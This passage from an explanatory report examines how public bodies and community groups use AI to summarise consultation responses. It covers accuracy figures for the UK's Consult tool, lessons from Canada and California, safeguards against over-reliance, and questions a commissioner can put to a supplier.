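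In a recent consultation on a local plan for Greater Cambridge, planners gave people a real choice about whether AI would summarise their responses, and about 5% opted out, according to *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post from the UK housing ministry (MHCLG). This doesn't contradict the German result, because the figure covers only people who responded and would leave out anyone the AI had deterred from responding at all.

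Experience may also make people more accepting. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants in a study that used AI interviews accepted AI for collecting and combining views, but not for making the final decision. Some wanted to check its summaries against the transcripts. But people may take part and still resent the AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that using AI for political outreach did not significantly affect people's willingness to participate, in either the United States or Britain. However, people found AI outreach less acceptable, thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid future campaigns.

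### Safeguards against over-reliance

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Enríquez and colleagues propose four safeguards against over-reliance on AI. People should validate whatever the AI generates. The software should offer several options, because people can anchor on a single recommendation. AI help should be opt-in. The design should also include some friction, so that accepting the AI's conclusion isn't the easiest choice.

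These proposals are sensible, but the paper doesn't test whether they prevent dependence. Validation is probably the easiest to do badly. Few Habermolt users, for example, revised what their agents had written. Asking members to find one thing missing from a summary would give them more to do than asking them to approve it. Offering several options helps only if the options differ in substance, since three wordings of one compromise still point the group towards that compromise. Making AI optional is difficult in a group because one member can't easily ignore a summary that everyone else is discussing. The group could instead decide at the start of each meeting which tasks to hand over to AI.

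Enríquez and colleagues also cite research showing that AI summaries underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the contributions. A commissioner can easily check for the order effect by shuffling the contributions, running the software again and comparing the summaries. For minority views, they recommend giving participants a way to report summaries that misrepresent them.

### How public bodies use these tools

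Governments mostly use AI to sort the written responses people send in, not to mediate between people. The best-documented example is Consult, which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built to analyse public consultations. According to DSIT's May 2025 transparency record, *Consult*, a language model first judges whether each response agrees with the proposal. It then draws topics from batches of responses, merges duplicate topics, rewords them neutrally and assigns them to individual responses. Officials can edit the results, and they write the final report.

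In an early test, two policy advisers and the software labelled the same responses by theme, and a senior adviser supplied the correct answers. The software matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. The two advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time, so human labelling is also an imperfect standard.

Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to find a match. The notes to the announcement give a fairer comparison using F1, a score that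 falls when a coder misses themes or adds wrong ones. Consult still did well on this measure, scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

The experts took 22 hours to check the output, or about 1.6 seconds per response. They can't have read every response in that time, so they must have checked a sample or looked mainly at the themes. In an earlier Scottish consultation, reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per response, according to DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. They left the software's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. DSIT is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider rollout in 2027.

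Local councils have found that the reported time savings from AI cover only part of the job. A tool called PlanAI cut the analysis of one set of planning responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, and five other planning authorities reported savings of around 90%. But the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) says some of them spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the analysis. Some early reports also didn't distinguish between issues raised by many people and those raised by few.

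Canada's experience shows why the original responses should be public. In October 2025, its innovation ministry, ISED, collected more than 64,600 responses from over 11,300 people about the country's AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) says the ministry used four language models to find common themes. The ministry reported at least 90% success in categorising responses, but BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that it didn't explain what counted as success. If success meant categorising a response correctly, a 90% rate would allow about 6,500 errors.

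*An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) criticised the government's account of the results. Because ISED had published the data, journalists could count how often people mentioned each topic, and BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* found a divided public. Counting keywords is also crude, but it gave readers a second account to compare with the official one.

California officials asked state employees how to make government more efficient and received 2,477 comments from 1,469 people. They hoped to rank the most popular solutions, but the comments were too long and varied to count that way. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes how researchers instead read a random sample, drew up categories by hand and had AI apply them to the rest. The AI sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes to a comment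 it couldn't interpret, so staff improved the instructions and labelled the remaining difficult cases themselves.

### A consultation of 10,000 people

Suppose a city asks its residents about a new transport plan, and 10,000 people each write three answers, or 30,000 in total. Few of these residents would have sorted the answers themselves, so they lose almost no practice if software does it. City staff might lose some, although British government departments already often pay outside consultants up to £100,000 per consultation for this work. At the water review's rate, the computing would cost about £144.

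The city should therefore use AI for translation, sorting and a first-draft summary, and use some of the time saved to check the results. At 23 seconds each, reviewing all 30,000 answers would take about 190 hours, or five weeks for one person. That is a reasonable amount of time for a plan that will shape the city for decades. If the city can't spare it, staff should at least read a random sample before they see the software's themes. If one person in 200 raises a particular problem, a sample of 600 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

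Staff should also read by hand the answers of anyone who opts out. At the Cambridge rate, that would be about 500 people. The report shouldn't present the number of comments as a measure of public opinion, because people chose whether to respond. In Canada's consultation, for example, ISED lists 35% of contributors under IT, technology and cybersecurity.

So far the residents have answered questions without deliberating. The city could add deliberation by inviting a smaller, representative group to discuss the results face to face. California is trying a similar design for a consultation on AI and work. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) announced an open call for ideas, followed by live forums for a smaller group that reflects the state's workforce. The questionnaire closed in July, and according to Engaged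 California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), the small-group discussions have begun. The city's small group should write its own recommendations, with AI limited to translation, transcription and looking up what the 10,000 people wrote.

### A housing cooperative that meets every month

The trade-off in using AI is different for thirty households that jointly own a building and meet monthly to decide on repairs, charges and who gets the empty flat. The same people will have to settle the next dispute, and they need each other's cooperation to carry out their decisions. They can all fit in one room, so they gain little from software designed for large groups.

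Time saved is a poor guide to which tasks the cooperative should give to AI. If AI writes the minutes and saves the secretary two hours a month, the cooperative gains 24 hours a year and loses almost no practice in deliberating. If AI also sums up each discussion and proposes a decision, it might save each of the thirty members 20 minutes per monthly meeting, or 120 hours a year in total, but members would have spent those hours working out what they agree on.

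The cooperative should accept transcription, and keep translation permanently for anyone who needs it. Members should sum up the discussion themselves before asking the software what they missed, and they should write their own decisions. If they are struggling to run meetings at all, they could use more help at first and then phase it out, holding an occasional meeting without AI to check how they manage.

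There should be exceptions. If an engineer reports that the building's cladding is a fire risk, the members should use whatever helps them compare the repair options correctly and quickly, because a mistake could kill someone. They should also use AI if the cooperative would otherwise stop meeting. A group that relies on software for a difficult year still gets more practice at deliberating than one that leaves everything to a managing agent.

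### Questions to put to a supplier

Before signing a contract, a commissioner should ask for written answers to these questions and, where possible, a demonstration on the group's own material.

- Can we switch each task off separately? A group that wants to keep transcription but write its own summaries can't do so if the supplier sells them as one feature.
- Can members write their own version before they see the software's? If the draft always appears first, it will frame the discussion.
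- How often does the software agree with human coders, and how often do they agree with each other? The supplier should use the same measure for both and give separate results for views that few people hold.
- What does it do with a comment that it can't interpret? "It has never happened" is a bad answer.
- Can participants trace every claim in a summary back to someone's actual words, and correct it?
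- What happens to the contributions of people who opt out of AI, and who reads them?
- How many hours of staff time did your last three customers spend on preparing data and checking results?
- Which model and instructions do you use, and will you tell us when they change? California's officials keep a record of both, so that they can repeat an analysis or audit it later.
- If you double the price or close down, can we take our records to another supplier and carry on?
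- Have you compared groups that lost your tool with groups that never had it? Few suppliers are likely to have done this. One that hasn't should at least agree to let the commissioner hold meetings without the tool and publish what happens.
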